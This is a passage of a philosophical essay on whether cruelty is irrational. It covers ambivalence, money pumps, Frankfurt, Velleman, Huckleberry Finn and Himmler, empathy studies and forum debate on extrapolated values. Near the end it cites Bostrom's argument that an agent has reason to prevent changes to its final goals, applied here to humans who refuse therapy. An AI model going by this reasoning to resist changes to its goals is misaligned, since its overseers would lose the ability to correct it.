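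Concern for one's self-image is hard to separate from concern for the victim. Nussbaum thinks emotions are always about things that matter in the person's own life, but that we can still love those things for their own sake. She grieved for her mother because it was *her* mother, and this did not make her grief selfish. Similarly, the lorry driver who feels agent-regret is upset that *he* killed the child, but he would have no reason to be upset if the child's death were not terrible in itself.

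Williams suggests asking whether someone's unease about harm he has caused would go away if he learned that an insurance company had paid the victim. If it would, he sees the harm as a cost that somebody has to cover. The lorry driver, by contrast, may want to do something for the family himself, even if only as a gesture. We could similarly ask the torturer whether he would rather that the prisoner recovered or that he himself forgot what happened. If he cares only about his self-image, forgetting would be enough.

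The torturer may also be afraid that the prisoner will identify him in court after the war. That fear would disappear if the prisoner died, so it is not concern for the prisoner.

Only a torturer's distress at his prisoner's pain bears directly on the argument, because only that distress conflicts with wanting the prisoner to suffer. A thoroughly cruel man could dislike blood, feel ashamed of his job and fear prison, and simply wish he could hurt people cleanly, respectably and in secret. Shame can matter indirectly, if it comes from his belief that people ought to be merciful. Distress over the prisoner's pain also has to be of the right kind, since a torturer could be upset that his prisoner fainted because he wanted the pain to continue.

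### When distress is good evidence of a competing value

Distress over harming someone is good evidence that a person values the victim's welfare if the distress rises and falls with how much he thinks the victim suffers. It should also persist when he sees no blood, has nothing to fear and knows that nobody will find out.

A torturer's distress is even better evidence that he cares about his victim if he also has related feelings, such as hope that the victim will heal and relief when the victim is released. The philosopher Bennett Helm, whom Brady discusses, thinks that having one emotion commits a person to having related ones. But Brady points out that a whole group of emotions can be unwarranted. Someone who fears flying although he knows it is safe may also feel relieved when the plane lands, and then he has two recalcitrant emotions instead of one. A torturer might likewise disown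 both his pity and his relief.

We should therefore also consider what he does about his feelings. If he values the prisoner's welfare, he will probably give something up for it when he can, for example by smuggling in water at some risk to himself. He will also want more than an end to his own discomfort. Suppose a pill would stop his sickness but leave the prisoner in just as much pain. If he refused it because he thought he ought to feel sick at what he was doing, that would be strong evidence of a competing value. Taking it would be weaker evidence against such a value, because the soldier who sleeps badly after eleven years might take it too and still care about the man he shot.

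Little of the research on people who harm others meets these conditions. The Vietnam and Iraq surveys recorded veterans' symptoms but not what they were distressed about, and the sadistic participants who felt low after hurting someone may not have been thinking of the victim. Crockett and colleagues' shock experiment comes closest, because the choosers were anonymous and saw no blood, but it measured choices, not distress.

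## When does inner conflict amount to irrationality?

Suppose the militia torturer's distress meets all the conditions for good evidence, so that he really cares about the prisoner he wants to hurt. Then his values conflict, which is the argument's second step. The third step is that such a conflict is incoherent, but people often want incompatible things without being irrational. Williams's man, for example, is torn between going to sea and staying with his sick father. To show that the torturer is irrational, a defender of the argument has to find a rule of rationality that he breaks.

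### Hurting at a cost

Suppose the torturer gets 10 units of satisfaction and 6 of distress from hurting the prisoner, and 0 from leaving him alone, where one unit is the value he places on a cigarette. Hurting the prisoner has a total value of 10 − 6 = 4, which is more than 0, so he does it and feels terrible about it. He would give up three cigarettes for the chance, but not five. If his distress rose to 12, the total would be −2, and he would leave the prisoner alone and feel frustrated.

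The torturer's preferences are consistent in both cases. Someone who always prefers the option with the higher total can't have circular preferences like the tea drinker's, because a circle would require an option's total to be higher than itself. The torturer's distress only lowers the price he will pay, much as a long drive lowers what someone who hates driving will pay for a concert.

The arithmetic is the same whether the 6 units stand for his own lost peace of mind or for how much he minds the boy's pain. If he minds the boy's pain, he wants the boy to suffer and also wants him not to. Feldman and Hazlett explain in *In Defense of Ambivalence* that this isn't a contradiction, because a person can want something and also want its opposite, even though nobody can both want something and fail to want it. He is bound to be partly disappointed, but he hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

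### Paying to end up where he started

Now suppose a clerk keeps the list of tonight's beatings. The torturer pays him one cigarette to add the boy's name, and an hour later pays him another to cross it off. He has learned nothing new in between. All evening he has had the same three preferences:

- He would rather have the name on the list and be one cigarette poorer than have it off the list and keep all his cigarettes.
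- He would rather have the name off the list and be two cigarettes poorer than have it on the list and be one poorer.
- If the name is off the list, he would rather have all his cigarettes than be two poorer.

This torturer really is incoherent. His first two preferences lead him to give up two cigarettes, and judged by his third, he ends up worse off than when he started. He breaks transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Under that rule, his first two preferences would commit him to preferring the situation in which he has given up two cigarettes for nothing. Decision theorists call this kind of trap a money pump because the clerk could repeat the trick until the torturer had no cigarettes left.

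No set of totals could describe these preferences. He would make the first payment only if hurting the boy were worth over 1 unit more to him than sparing him, and the second only if the reverse were true. The torturer in the earlier example, who values hurting at 4 and sparing at 0, would pay to add the name but not to remove it. That torturer vomits in the yard, while the man with circular preferences might feel cheerful all evening, so distress is a poor guide to which of them has broken a rule.

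A generous person can have the same pattern of preferences as the torturer. Suppose a woman with this pattern pays her bank £1 to send her brother £100, then pays another £1 to cancel the transfer. She ends up £2 poorer, and her brother gets nothing. She has been irrational, but nobody would conclude that generosity is irrational. She could avoid this cycle by letting the gift go through or by never ordering it, and transitivity gives her no reason to choose one over the other. The torturer could likewise avoid it by leaving the boy's name on the list.

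### Wanting revenge at night and mercy in the morning

The torturer might also make both trades because his preferences change. Perhaps he wants revenge every night and regrets it every morning. He would still waste two cigarettes, but he would not violate transitivity, because he never has all three preferences at the same time. His night and morning rankings differ, but each is transitive.

His trouble is with planning. Suppose that the beatings now take place at noon. If he knows at night that he will cross the name off in the morning, he can see that by paying the clerk he will only lose two cigarettes, and the boy will not be beaten. He does better to keep the cigarettes, even by the standards he has at night.

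The torturer could instead try to stop himself from changing the decision. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, recounts Derek Parfit's example of an idealistic Russian nobleman who leaves his land to the peasants in a document that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. The torturer could make the clerk give a similar promise. Both men would then be planning against their own later wishes, as Hortense does with her thugs. The method works for a generous plan as well as a vengeful one.

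A change of preference isn't always a fault, either. If the torturer changes his mind because he has found out how young the boy is, he was just unlucky to have given up the cigarette the night before.

### Having no ranking at all

Real ambivalence may be more complicated than these examples. The torturer may be so torn between hurting the boy and sparing him that he neither prefers one option nor values them equally. If he valued them equally, the offer of one cigarette for sparing the boy would make him prefer to spare him, but he may be just as torn after the offer. His preferences are then incomplete, which breaks another rule of standard decision theory, that for any two options a person should either prefer one or value them equally.

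People disagree about whether having incoherent preferences is a fault. *Superintelligence isn’t Approximated by a Rational Agent*, a forum post, describes a common argument that it is. On this argument, agents without coherent preferences risk choosing "dominated" strategies, which leave them worse off than necessary, and a highly intelligent agent would be unlikely to do that. According to the post, Elliot Thornley questioned the argument in 2023, suggesting that an agent could have gaps in its preferences and still avoid such losses. Yudkowsky, who had popularised the argument, asked him for a concrete example.

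The torn torturer might pay a cigarette to put the name on the list, since he has no preference against it, and then be tempted to pay another to take it off. But he can protect himself by never accepting anything worse than what he has already turned down. When he made the first payment, he turned down having the name off the list and keeping all his cigarettes, so he will refuse to have it off the list with two cigarettes gone. More complicated choices may be harder to handle, but being unable to decide doesn't by itself make someone a money pump.

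### The pill test

Suppose someone offers the torturer the pill that would end his distress without easing the boy's pain. If the distress matters to him only as an unpleasant feeling, like a headache, he has every reason to take it. Hurting the boy would then be worth ten cigarettes to him instead of four, so he should be willing to give up as many as six for the pill. Taking it would end his inner conflict and make him more consistently cruel.

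If the distress expresses care for the boy, the pill is much less attractive, because it removes the distress but not what he is distressed about. The pill could also change what he does later. Suppose that next week he could hurt another prisoner, which would give him 5 units of satisfaction and 6 of distress. Without the pill, he would leave that prisoner alone, because 5 − 6 is −1. After taking it, he would hurt the prisoner, so if he cares about what happens to prisoners, he has a reason to refuse the pill.

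Frankfurt's (2005) account of caring in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* suggests a further reason to refuse such a pill, though he doesn't discuss one himself. A person who cares about something, unlike someone who idly wants to flick away a crumb, also wants to go on wanting it and will try to revive the desire if it starts to fade. So if the torturer cares about the boy, he won't welcome a pill that makes him indifferent to the boy's pain.

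The test isn't perfect. A man might refuse the pill because he is afraid of side effects or proud of his endurance. Distress can also be partly a nuisance and partly an expression of care. If 2 of the 6 units are nausea and the other 4 are concern for the boy, the torturer could reasonably pay for a pill that stopped only the nausea.

Neither answer to the test shows that the torturer is irrational. If he takes the pill, he gets rid of the conflict and keeps the cruelty. If he refuses it, he probably has two conflicting values, but he can still rank his options without circular preferences.

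### Frankfurt on ambivalence

Frankfurt thinks ambivalence is a disorder even if a person's choices are orderly, but he doesn't count every conflict as ambivalence. An ambivalent person sides with both conflicting desires, which Frankfurt calls "a disease of the will". He calls people who side with only one "wholehearted". Feldman and Hazlett illustrate his view with a reluctant smoker, who craves a cigarette but sides firmly with her wish not to smoke. She isn't ambivalent, because she regards the craving as alien to her.

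To become wholehearted, a person has to disown the unwanted desire, but he doesn't have to get rid of it. Frankfurt imagines having a sudden urge to kill a son he loves. He would recoil from the urge, and he thinks it would give him no reason to kill his son, not even one outweighed by stronger reasons. If the torturer disowns his pity in this way, he stops giving his 6 units of concern any weight against his 10 units of satisfaction. He may still vomit, but by Frankfurt's standard his will is healthy.

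Frankfurt therefore gives the defender a reason to call the torturer's conflict a disorder, but no reason to expect that resolving it would make the torturer kinder. Frankfurt seems to accept this. A Metapsychology review of his book *The Reasons of Love* says he thinks someone can be "dreadfully and irredeemably wicked" and still love himself.

A defender might get more help from Frankfurt's comments on Hume. Hume wrote that a man can prefer the end of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without going against reason. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no error of logic, but he thinks anyone who had it would be crazy. He calls such a person "volitionally irrational" for being willing to do what the rest of us could not bring ourselves to do. Perhaps torturing a boy for the sake of his pain is irrational in the same sense.

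But Hume's man isn't torn, and Frankfurt would think him even less sane for making such a choice calmly. If the torturer is irrational in this way, his vomiting is a sign that part of him is still sane, so an argument that treats his distress as evidence of irrationality would have things backwards. It is also doubtful that Frankfurt would count cruelty as irrational in this way. The ends he says no rational person could pursue for their own sake are harms to oneself, such as death, disability and misery. He allows that other people's deepest concerns may drive them to destroy what we love, and that there may be no convincing grounds for calling either side irrational.

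### Velleman and the Rat Man

Velleman replies to Frankfurt with one of Freud's cases. The patient, known as the Rat Man, loved his father desperately and also hated him violently. One of his symptoms was repeatedly doing something and then undoing it. Freud blamed a battle between love and hatred, so the case seems to support Frankfurt.

Velleman points out, though, that most people have some deep hostility towards parents they love, and they don't develop the Rat Man's symptoms. He thinks the symptoms came from how the Rat Man dealt with his hatred. The Rat Man often thought of harm coming to his father, but insisted that these were only "trains of thought" and not wishes. He redirected his anger at himself and at Freud. He also spoke of a criminal act that he clearly remembered committing but did not recognise as his own. Velleman concludes that the Rat Man was suffering from something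 like the cure that Frankfurt recommends.

Velleman grants that Frankfurt doesn't recommend repression, since Frankfurt wants people to reject a desire knowingly rather than hide it from themselves. But Velleman doubts that knowing rejection would have been much healthier for the Rat Man. The difference between rejection and repression is also less clear than it sounds. In lectures from 2004, Frankfurt describes how people put up "barriers of repression and inhibition" against unacceptable feelings, sometimes without knowing it. Davenport (2015), in *The Virtues of Ambivalence*, defends Frankfurt but agrees that he is unclear about how wholeheartedness differs from repression. Davenport thinks critics who follow Velleman have missed the best version of Frankfurt's view, which comes from Frankfurt's earlier work.

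Frankfurt also worries about ambivalence because he thinks a person's deepest concerns make him who he is, so an ambivalent person loses part of himself whichever way he chooses. Velleman finds this hard to believe when he applies it to particular people. Agamemnon sacrificed his own daughter, and the story would lose much of its power if he were no longer the same man when his wife murdered him for it. Velleman suspects that wholeheartedness appeals to us because we fear our mixed feelings and wish we could banish them.

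A single patient is weak evidence, especially when we know him mainly through Freud's interpretations. Velleman thinks the lesson doesn't depend on Freud's theories, because we already know from common sense that anger at someone we love is easier to deal with if we let it mix with our other feelings about them. That seems right for most people, though some may do well by ignoring a feeling until it goes away.

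A torturer who blames his vomiting on bad food is hiding his pity, much as the Rat Man hid his hatred. On Velleman's view, the torturer would be healthier if he admitted that he pities the boy. His pity might then soften his hatred. But he doesn't have to act on a feeling he has admitted, any more than the Rat Man had to act on his hatred. He might also go on hurting the boy while openly torn about it.

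### Reasons to stay torn

Feldman and Hazlett defend ambivalence more directly. They describe Sergio, who has fun with his boyfriend David but finds him shallow, and worries that he is a snob for minding. Part of him wants to stay and part of him wants to leave. If he made up his mind, he might leave, and he would then be miserably lonely if David were his only prospect. Feldman and Hazlett conclude that Sergio is better off ambivalent, and that cases like his are common enough to count against Frankfurt's ideal.

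Frankfurt could answer that Sergio would be happier still if he loved David wholeheartedly. He has also conceded that feeling drawn in several directions is sometimes reasonable, though he denies that anyone should want this for its own sake. But Feldman and Hazlett are asking what makes a person's life go well, and so, to a large extent, is Frankfurt when he calls ambivalence a disease. Even if ambivalence always made people worse off, it wouldn't follow that they were irrational, since catching the flu also makes people worse off without making them irrational.

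Lippitt (2015), in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man*, argues that one important kind of forgiveness, of oneself as well as of others, involves an ambivalence that is hard to reconcile with Frankfurt's ideal. For example, a woman may sincerely forgive the man who informed on her brother while part of her still resents him. We wouldn't tell her to wait until she had no mixed feelings before forgiving him. Brunning (2015), in *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict*, criticises the more general ideal of a mind free of conflict, which he traces back to Plato. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* proposes humility as an alternative ideal and treats the self as multiple and precarious.

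If these philosophers are right, some conflicts are worth keeping, and the torturer's may be one of them. As long as he is torn, something in him still speaks for the boy. Someone who wanted him to stop would be foolish to urge him to make up his mind, because he might make it up the wrong way. (Korsgaard's demand for unity is a different one, since she thinks a bad action divides even a person who feels no conflict.)

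### What suppression can cost

Inner conflict is not incoherent in itself, but people can make mistakes when they try to suppress it, such as putting in more effort than the relief is worth. Suppose the torturer values hurting the boy at 10, and can reduce his own distress from 6 to 1 by drinking and never looking at the boy's face. If the drawbacks of doing this amount to 3, hurting the boy is worth 10 − 1 − 3 = 6 to him, which is better than the 4 he gets if he puts up with feeling sick. If the drawbacks amount to 7, he is left with only 2 and would do better to put up with the sickness.

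He may also underestimate what he will suffer later. If he expects 6 units of distress but years of bad sleep will add 8 more, the true total is 10 − 14 = −4, and by his own standards he should leave the boy alone. This is perhaps the best case for the third step, because it shows how a cruel person could be mistaken about what he wants most. But the contrast between the Vietnam veterans and the volunteers in Congo suggests that later suffering varies a great deal, and a torturer who correctly expects to sleep well is not making this mistake.

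Suppression can also distort what people believe. Velleman describes the Rat Man's repression as a habit of misinterpreting himself, and a torturer who insists that he has a weak stomach may be doing the same. He believes this because it is comfortable, not because of good evidence, which is irrational whatever he goes on to do. The belief may also lead him to predict his own reactions badly, so that he changes his diet and is surprised when he vomits again. But he could correct the belief and still want the boy to suffer.

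The torturer's plans may also fail. Frankfurt notes that a person may judge an action appropriate, or even required, and then find he cannot go through with it. The torturer might promise his commander a confession by morning and then be unable to touch the boy. Or he might beat the boy and then spend the night bandaging him, so that he gets neither his revenge nor the comfort of having been merciful. This would resemble the Rat Man's doing and undoing, and it is the form of suppressed conflict closest to the money pump.

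Someone who keeps making plans he can't carry out is reasoning badly about himself. He could solve the problem by giving up cruelty, but he could also get someone else to do the hurting, much as the superiors of Reserve Police Battalion 101 did after Józefów.

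## Would the same reasoning count against kindness?

The argument is supposed to use the militia torturer's inner conflict to show that he should listen to his pity, so a defender can't simply assume this, however obvious it may seem. Kind people have inner conflicts too. They suppress strong feelings to do what they think is right, and some of them suffer for it. If suppression and distress show that a value is incoherent, many admirable values are incoherent. Philosophers call this a parity objection, the complaint that someone has treated like cases differently.

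Suppose a woman looks after her father, who has dementia. He calls her a thief and hits her when she washes him. She has to suppress her anger to be kind to him, and on bad nights she cries in her car because she has caught herself wishing he would die. Her kindness also conflicts with other things she wants, such as sleep and a life of her own. By the reasoning of the argument's first three steps, her devotion to him is irrational. Hardly anyone would accept that, so something must be wrong with the reasoning.

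### Huckleberry Finn and Heinrich Himmler

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses a similar case from Mark Twain's novel. Huck, a boy from slave-owning Missouri, is helping his friend Jim escape from Miss Watson, who owns him. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience torments him because he thinks he is helping to rob Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He is so miserable that he almost wishes he were dead, and when he decides to turn Jim in, he at once feels light and happy. As he sets off in the canoe to do it, Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaway slaves ask about the man on the raft, Huck can't bring himself to give Jim up and tells them that the man is white.

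Huck goes back to the raft feeling low, because he is sure he has done wrong. If distress after an act showed that the value behind it was at fault, he ought to give up his loyalty to Jim. But he asks himself whether he would feel any better if he had handed Jim over, and decides that he would feel just as bad. So he can't use his misery to decide which of his two values to drop. He resolves to stop bothering about right and wrong and to do whatever comes handiest.

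Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the SS and the Nazi concentration camps. In October 1943, at Posen in occupied Poland, Himmler spoke to SS generals about the murder of the Jews. He said that most of them knew what it was like to see hundreds of corpses lying side by side, and he praised them for enduring this while having "remained decent fellows". On Bennett's reading, Himmler wanted his men to have the strength to keep their sympathy for other people and overcome it, and he thought that losing it was the easier course, taken by weak men. Himmler himself suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician, Felix Kersten, attributed to a division that ran through his whole life.

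The evidence about Himmler's inner life isn't strong, because it suited him to describe mass murder as a sacrifice by the murderers, and stomach trouble has many causes. But the parity objection needs only someone like the man Bennett describes, and Bennett is surely right that some churchmen who ordered the torture of heretics suffered in this way.

As Bennett describes them, Huck and Himmler have much the same inner conflict. Each sincerely accepts certain principles, has a fellow feeling that opposes them, and thinks it would be weak to give in to that feeling. Each overrides part of himself and feels sick. Someone who knew only about their inner struggles could not tell which of them had saved a man and which had organised a genocide. We judge them differently because of what they did to other people. Bennett calls a morality bad when he deeply disapproves of its principles, and he doesn't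 claim that he can prove his own is better.

Bennett's third example, Jonathan Edwards, is even more awkward for a defender. Edwards, an eighteenth-century American preacher and philosopher, taught that people deserve eternal torment. He reasoned that a punishment should be as bad as the crime, and that any crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad, so the right punishment is endless pain. He expected the saints in heaven to watch the damned and rejoice. Bennett calls this morality worse than Himmler's, and finds little sign that any of it troubled Edwards.

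Edwards tormented nobody, but he approved of the suffering as just in itself, whereas Himmler told Kersten that the killing was a burden he had to bear for the sake of something greater. Edwards therefore comes closer to having a cruel value. If freedom from conflict showed that a value was rational, he would also be the most rational of the three.

Bennett points out that Huck can give reasons for obeying his conscience and turning Jim in, but none for helping him. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) takes this to mean that when sympathy defeats morality, irrationality has triumphed over reason, even if the result is good. James Montmarquet later argued that Huck deserves no praise, because he didn't believe that he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects that claim. Whether or not Huck deserves praise, he is a poor example for anyone who thinks that better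 reasoning alone makes people kinder, because reasoning more carefully from his own principles would have led him to send Jim back into slavery.

### Empathy takes effort

A defender might answer that sympathy comes naturally, while people have to force themselves to be cruel. Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019), in *Empathy Is Hard Work*, tested how readily people share a stranger's feelings when they are free not to. In the first version of the task, participants chose 40 times between two decks of cards, and each choice showed them a photograph of a child refugee. If they chose one deck, they had to try to feel what the child was feeling and write a sentence about it; if they chose the other, they had to describe the child's age and gender. Nobody asked them to give money or help, and they had to wait at least ten seconds before submitting either kind of answer, so the second deck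 saved them little time.

Across 11 studies with 1,204 people, participants chose the empathy deck about 36% of the time. They also avoided it when the people in the photographs were smiling, so they weren't only protecting themselves from sadness. They rated empathy as harder and more unpleasant than describing, and thought they were worse at it. The people who felt least successful at empathy tended to avoid it most. In two studies, the researchers told some participants after a practice round that they had done better at empathy than 95% of others. This group chose the empathy deck about half the time.

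The task may make empathy seem harder than it usually is, because a photograph of a stranger's face gives people little information. In another study by Cameron and colleagues, participants who read short descriptions of events preferred to empathise.

Other researchers have found the same avoidance, though not in every situation. In three studies, Vanbeneden, Woltin and Yzerbyt (2024), in *Are Observers Differentially Motivated to Empathize with Stigmatized Targets?*, let participants choose whether to empathize. Participants avoided empathy in all three, though in one they did not rate it as more demanding. They did not avoid empathy most with members of despised groups, such as drug addicts, although the researchers had expected them to.

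In Moche, Noryd and colleagues' *To empathize with a group or an individual?* (2025), 296 people chose empathy 34% of the time for a single stranger but 53% for a group. The group photographs showed a wider range of expressions, which may have made the feelings easier to guess.

It is less certain that people avoid empathy because of the effort. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, 24 healthy adults rated the empathy deck as more effortful, but those who found it especially effortful were hardly less likely to choose it (a correlation of −0.09). A weak link would be easy to miss in a sample that small, and Cameron and colleagues had found only a weak one (−0.23).

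A good nurse can care about her patients without feeling their pain, so being kind isn't the same as sharing a feeling. But compassion, the concern that makes people want to help, may also take effort. Julian Scheffer, who studied compassion with Cameron, says in Neuroscience News' *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others* that people may be unwilling to feel it and may find it mentally taxing.

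The effort it takes to maintain a value doesn't show that the value is mistaken, just as finding long division tiring doesn't make the answers wrong. If effort made a value suspect, concern for strangers would be suspect too. Some of the volunteers in Congo probably found violence easier than many people find compassion. Cameron and Payne's experiment suggested that suppressing compassion can also have downsides, so both caring and trying not to care may be hard on people.

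### Desires that people learn to suppress

People can also suffer over a harmless desire because others have taught them to condemn it. Suppose a young man grows up believing his church's teaching that sex between men is a grave sin, then falls in love with another man. He is ashamed for weeks after they sleep together, but lonely and miserable when he keeps away. His suffering doesn't show that loving a man is incoherent.

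American psychiatrists once treated this kind of distress as a symptom. They stopped classifying homosexuality itself as a mental disorder in 1973, but the 1980 edition of their diagnostic manual included "ego-dystonic homosexuality", a diagnosis for people with persistent distress about their own same-sex attraction. Critics objected that most gay people could expect a period of distress in a society so hostile to them. The psychiatrists dropped the diagnosis in 1987.

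The young man's distress can support opposite conclusions. Someone who focuses on his shame after sex could conclude that his love conflicts with his values and that he should give it up, while someone who focuses on his misery when he keeps away could conclude the same about the church's rule. Choosing between these conclusions requires a further reason. An obvious one is that his love harms nobody, which also makes it very different from cruelty. But that is a fact about what he wants, not about his distress, and he would be just as distressed if he were ashamed of something harmful.

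### Guilt as cruelty turned inward

The argument assumes that cruel people have to suppress their sympathy. Friedrich Nietzsche and Sigmund Freud thought that peaceful people have to suppress their cruelty, and that suppressing it causes guilt.

In the second essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche discusses old laws that let creditors cut flesh from debtors who couldn't pay. He thinks this could count as repayment only because people enjoyed making others suffer. When people began living in organised states, which punished violence, they kept their old instincts but could no longer freely act on them against one another. Nietzsche thinks instincts with no outlet turn inward, so people began to torment themselves. He calls the result bad conscience.

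Freud, in *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930), gives a similar account of childhood. A child is angry with the parents who thwart him but doesn't attack them because he is afraid of losing their love. He takes their authority into his own mind, where it becomes what Freud calls the superego, and through it he directs at himself the aggression he wanted to direct at them. Each time he holds back an aggressive impulse, his conscience grows harsher. Freud thought this explained why the most virtuous people often reproach themselves the most.

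On this view, gentle people are the ones in conflict with themselves. An admirer of cruelty could reuse the five-step argument, replacing harm aversion with the wish to hurt, and conclude that no fully rational agent can stay gentle. Nietzsche and Freud did not argue this. Nietzsche called bad conscience an illness in the sense that pregnancy is one, since something new might come of it, and Freud thought guilt was part of what people must bear to have civilisation.

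Neither theory has much evidence. Nietzsche's history is largely guesswork, and Freud relied heavily on his own interpretations of patients. If guilt came mainly from aggression people hold back, those who act on it should suffer less, but MacNair found the opposite among Vietnam veterans. Freud himself gave a partly different explanation of remorse after a violent act. He thought a person can both love and hate his victim, and that he feels the love more strongly once he has satisfied the hatred.

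Still, the parity objection doesn't depend on Nietzsche and Freud being right. We can't tell from guilt alone whether a person has been suppressing sympathy or a wish to hurt, so a defender who thinks it is sympathy needs other evidence.

### What remains without false beliefs and social pressure

The defender's best reply is that if we could remove people's false beliefs and the pressure that others put on them, sympathy would persist and cruelty would not. Huck feels guilty because he believes that one person can own another, and because everyone around him has taught him so. Without that belief and that pressure, he would lose his guilt and still be fond of Jim. The young man would lose his shame and still be in love. Himmler believed that he had to destroy the Jews so that Germany could flourish. Without such beliefs he would have had no reason to kill them, but the corpses would have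 horrified him just as much. The daughter would still love her father, since her devotion doesn't depend on any mistake.

Bennett's real example of such a change is the poet Wilfred Owen, who began the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and became almost a pacifist. In one of Owen's poems, a man who is too slow to put on his mask chokes to death on gas, and Owen says that anyone who had seen this would stop telling children how sweet it is to die for their country. Bennett thinks people should test their principles against their sympathies in this way, but he doesn't think sympathy should always win. A mother, for example, may have to hand her screaming child to a doctor despite her sympathy. He also thinks that someone who was right to fight in the Second World War should not have become a pacifist because of its horrors.

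Crockett and colleagues' shock experiment gives the defender some support, because people gave up money to spare a stranger even when nobody would know. But sympathy may depend partly on social pressure too, since parents and teachers praise children for it. It can also depend on false beliefs, as when some of Cameron's participants became more willing to empathise because the researchers had falsely told them they were good at it.

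Whether cruelty would fade under these conditions is a separate question. But a defender who gives this reply now judges a value by its reflective stability, or whether people would keep it on careful reflection, rather than by distress. Even if Huck had slept soundly after saving Jim and Himmler had never had stomach trouble, the defender would still favour Huck's loyalty over Himmler's principles, because those principles would still depend on false beliefs. Edwards was calm, but he would fail the test if he approved of hell only because of a mistake about God.

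Distress can still prompt people to reflect, as it did for Owen. It could have prompted Huck to reflect too. If he had then realized that nobody can own Jim, he would have dismissed his guilt and kept his friend.

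## Would cruel values survive careful reflection?

A defender of the argument can hope that cruelty is like Huck's guilt, and that anyone who wants others to suffer would stop wanting it after learning more and thinking longer. That depends on what cruel people would want under conditions nobody has ever been in.

A person's extrapolated values are what he would want if he knew more, thought longer and were free from outside pressure. In an example from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Fred wants the diamond but chooses box A because he doesn't know the diamond is in box B. His extrapolated wish is therefore for box B.

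Fred's case is easy because he wanted the diamond all along and was only wrong about where it was. Someone with a cruel value wants suffering for its own sake, as Fred wants the diamond. Learning more will help that person cause suffering, but it is much harder to say whether it would also make them stop wanting it.

### A dictator with nothing left to fear

In April 2026, Oliver Habryka asked on the forum LessWrong what Vladimir Putin would do if he had everything he wanted, no longer had to worry about keeping power, and could learn any fact and make himself wiser. His answer is the title of his essay, *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. Habryka argues that dictators are often cruel only to stay in power. He also thinks that the climb to the top selects mainly for competence, so a dictator needn't be much crueller than other people. Putin has friends, probably loves some people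 and shares most people's sense of beauty, and Habryka expects these attachments and tastes to shape most of what Putin would do with the world.

Habryka's argument allows for Putin keeping some cruel wishes. He imagines a ruler who hates a man named Bob and has him tortured forever. He calls this pretty bad, but thinks the good the ruler created would outweigh it unless the ruler also made vast numbers of new people to torture. So someone's extrapolated values can be "not that bad" in Habryka's sense and still include torturing Bob. He grants that some possible minds would want others to suffer after any amount of reflection, and argues only that they are rare. In the comments, he gives about a 3% chance that Putin actively wants torture, as opposed to hating particular people.

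That is too weak for the argument, which says that *no* fully rational agent can keep cruel values.

A reply posted on the forum on 6 May is much gloomier. Its author guesses that between 5% and 50% of people value others' suffering for its own sake, and would go on hurting people even with godlike powers and no enemies. The author also expects such people to be overrepresented among rulers, because people who would rather miss an opportunity than hurt someone fall behind in the competition for power. One commenter objected that this confuses being willing to hurt people with liking it. Baseball players have to run, but people who love running don't necessarily make better baseball players. Another commenter guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy. None of these numbers comes from data, and the range of 5% to 50% is so wide that it suggests its author is very unsure.

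### What the truth would do to hatred

Habryka thinks that almost no one with an intact mind would choose to keep believing important falsehoods, because true beliefs are so useful. Hatred that depends on a false belief would then disappear along with the belief.

Suppose the militia torturer learns that the boy never informed on his brother. He would presumably stop wanting the boy to suffer. But if he also learns who the informer was, he will want that man to suffer instead, because he still wants informers to suffer. It is hard to think of a fact that would remove this wish, since people do sometimes inform, and the torturer's view that they deserve pain isn't obviously a factual mistake.

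Thane Ruthenis, one of Habryka's critics, makes a similar point about hell. A religious zealot might want sinners to burn only because he thinks God wants it. He would then stop wanting it if he learned that there is no God. But he may have come to believe that a just world includes a hell, and then he could keep wanting sinners to burn even after losing his faith. If Jonathan Edwards was this second kind of zealot, correcting his theology would not have been enough to change what he wanted.

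Some hatred hardly involves beliefs. In the comments on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, one writer describes a man so obsessed with Bob that no amount of Bob's pain is enough, and each torment relieves his fury only briefly. Habryka replies that this sounds like a dysfunctional loop, not something people would endorse on reflection. The writer agrees that some people would be glad to be cured. But another man might correctly see that giving up his hatred would mean less suffering for Bob. Because he wants Bob to suffer, he would take care to reflect only in ways that preserved it.

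The man who hates Bob wouldn't be making an obvious mistake if he refused therapy. Petersen quotes Bostrom's argument that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because its future self is more likely to achieve them if it still has them. Most mothers would refuse a drug that made them indifferent to their children, however happy it made them. The man has the same sort of reason to refuse therapy. Someone who thinks cruel values wouldn't survive careful reflection could reply that such reflection requires being willing to give up any value, but by that standard the mothers aren't reflecting carefully either.

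### Enjoying power over people

Habryka thinks Putin probably loves being admired, and that people can admire him without suffering. Ruthenis replies that terrorising people gives a different thrill from being respected by them, but concedes that the overwhelming majority might lose the wish to terrorise others as they grew wiser.

Another commenter suggests asking whether a person would still want something if it stopped feeling good. People stop watching a film that bores them, but parents keep looking after their children even when it is no fun. The commenter guesses that people would lose interest in lording power over others if they stopped enjoying it, but wouldn't risk the world's future on that guess.

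This test can help show whether someone has a cruel value. If a bully would be just as happy to get the thrill without a victim, he wants the thrill and not the suffering. But the test doesn't show what he would give up on reflection. A film lover may know that he would stop watching films if they bored him, but that gives him no reason to stop while he still enjoys them.

Knowledge might even make some sadists harder to satisfy without hurting anyone. In Chester's noise experiment, sadistic participants got their extra enjoyment only when they thought the victim had suffered. An actor pretending to be in pain could satisfy them as long as they didn't know he was pretending, but someone who knew all the facts would know. Some sadists enjoy violent video games, though, so they may not all need a real victim. The commenter suggests giving people the enjoyment directly, perhaps in a more intense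 form. Habryka doubts that most people would choose this, and thinks it's a mistake to treat every preference as a preference for the enjoyment it brings.

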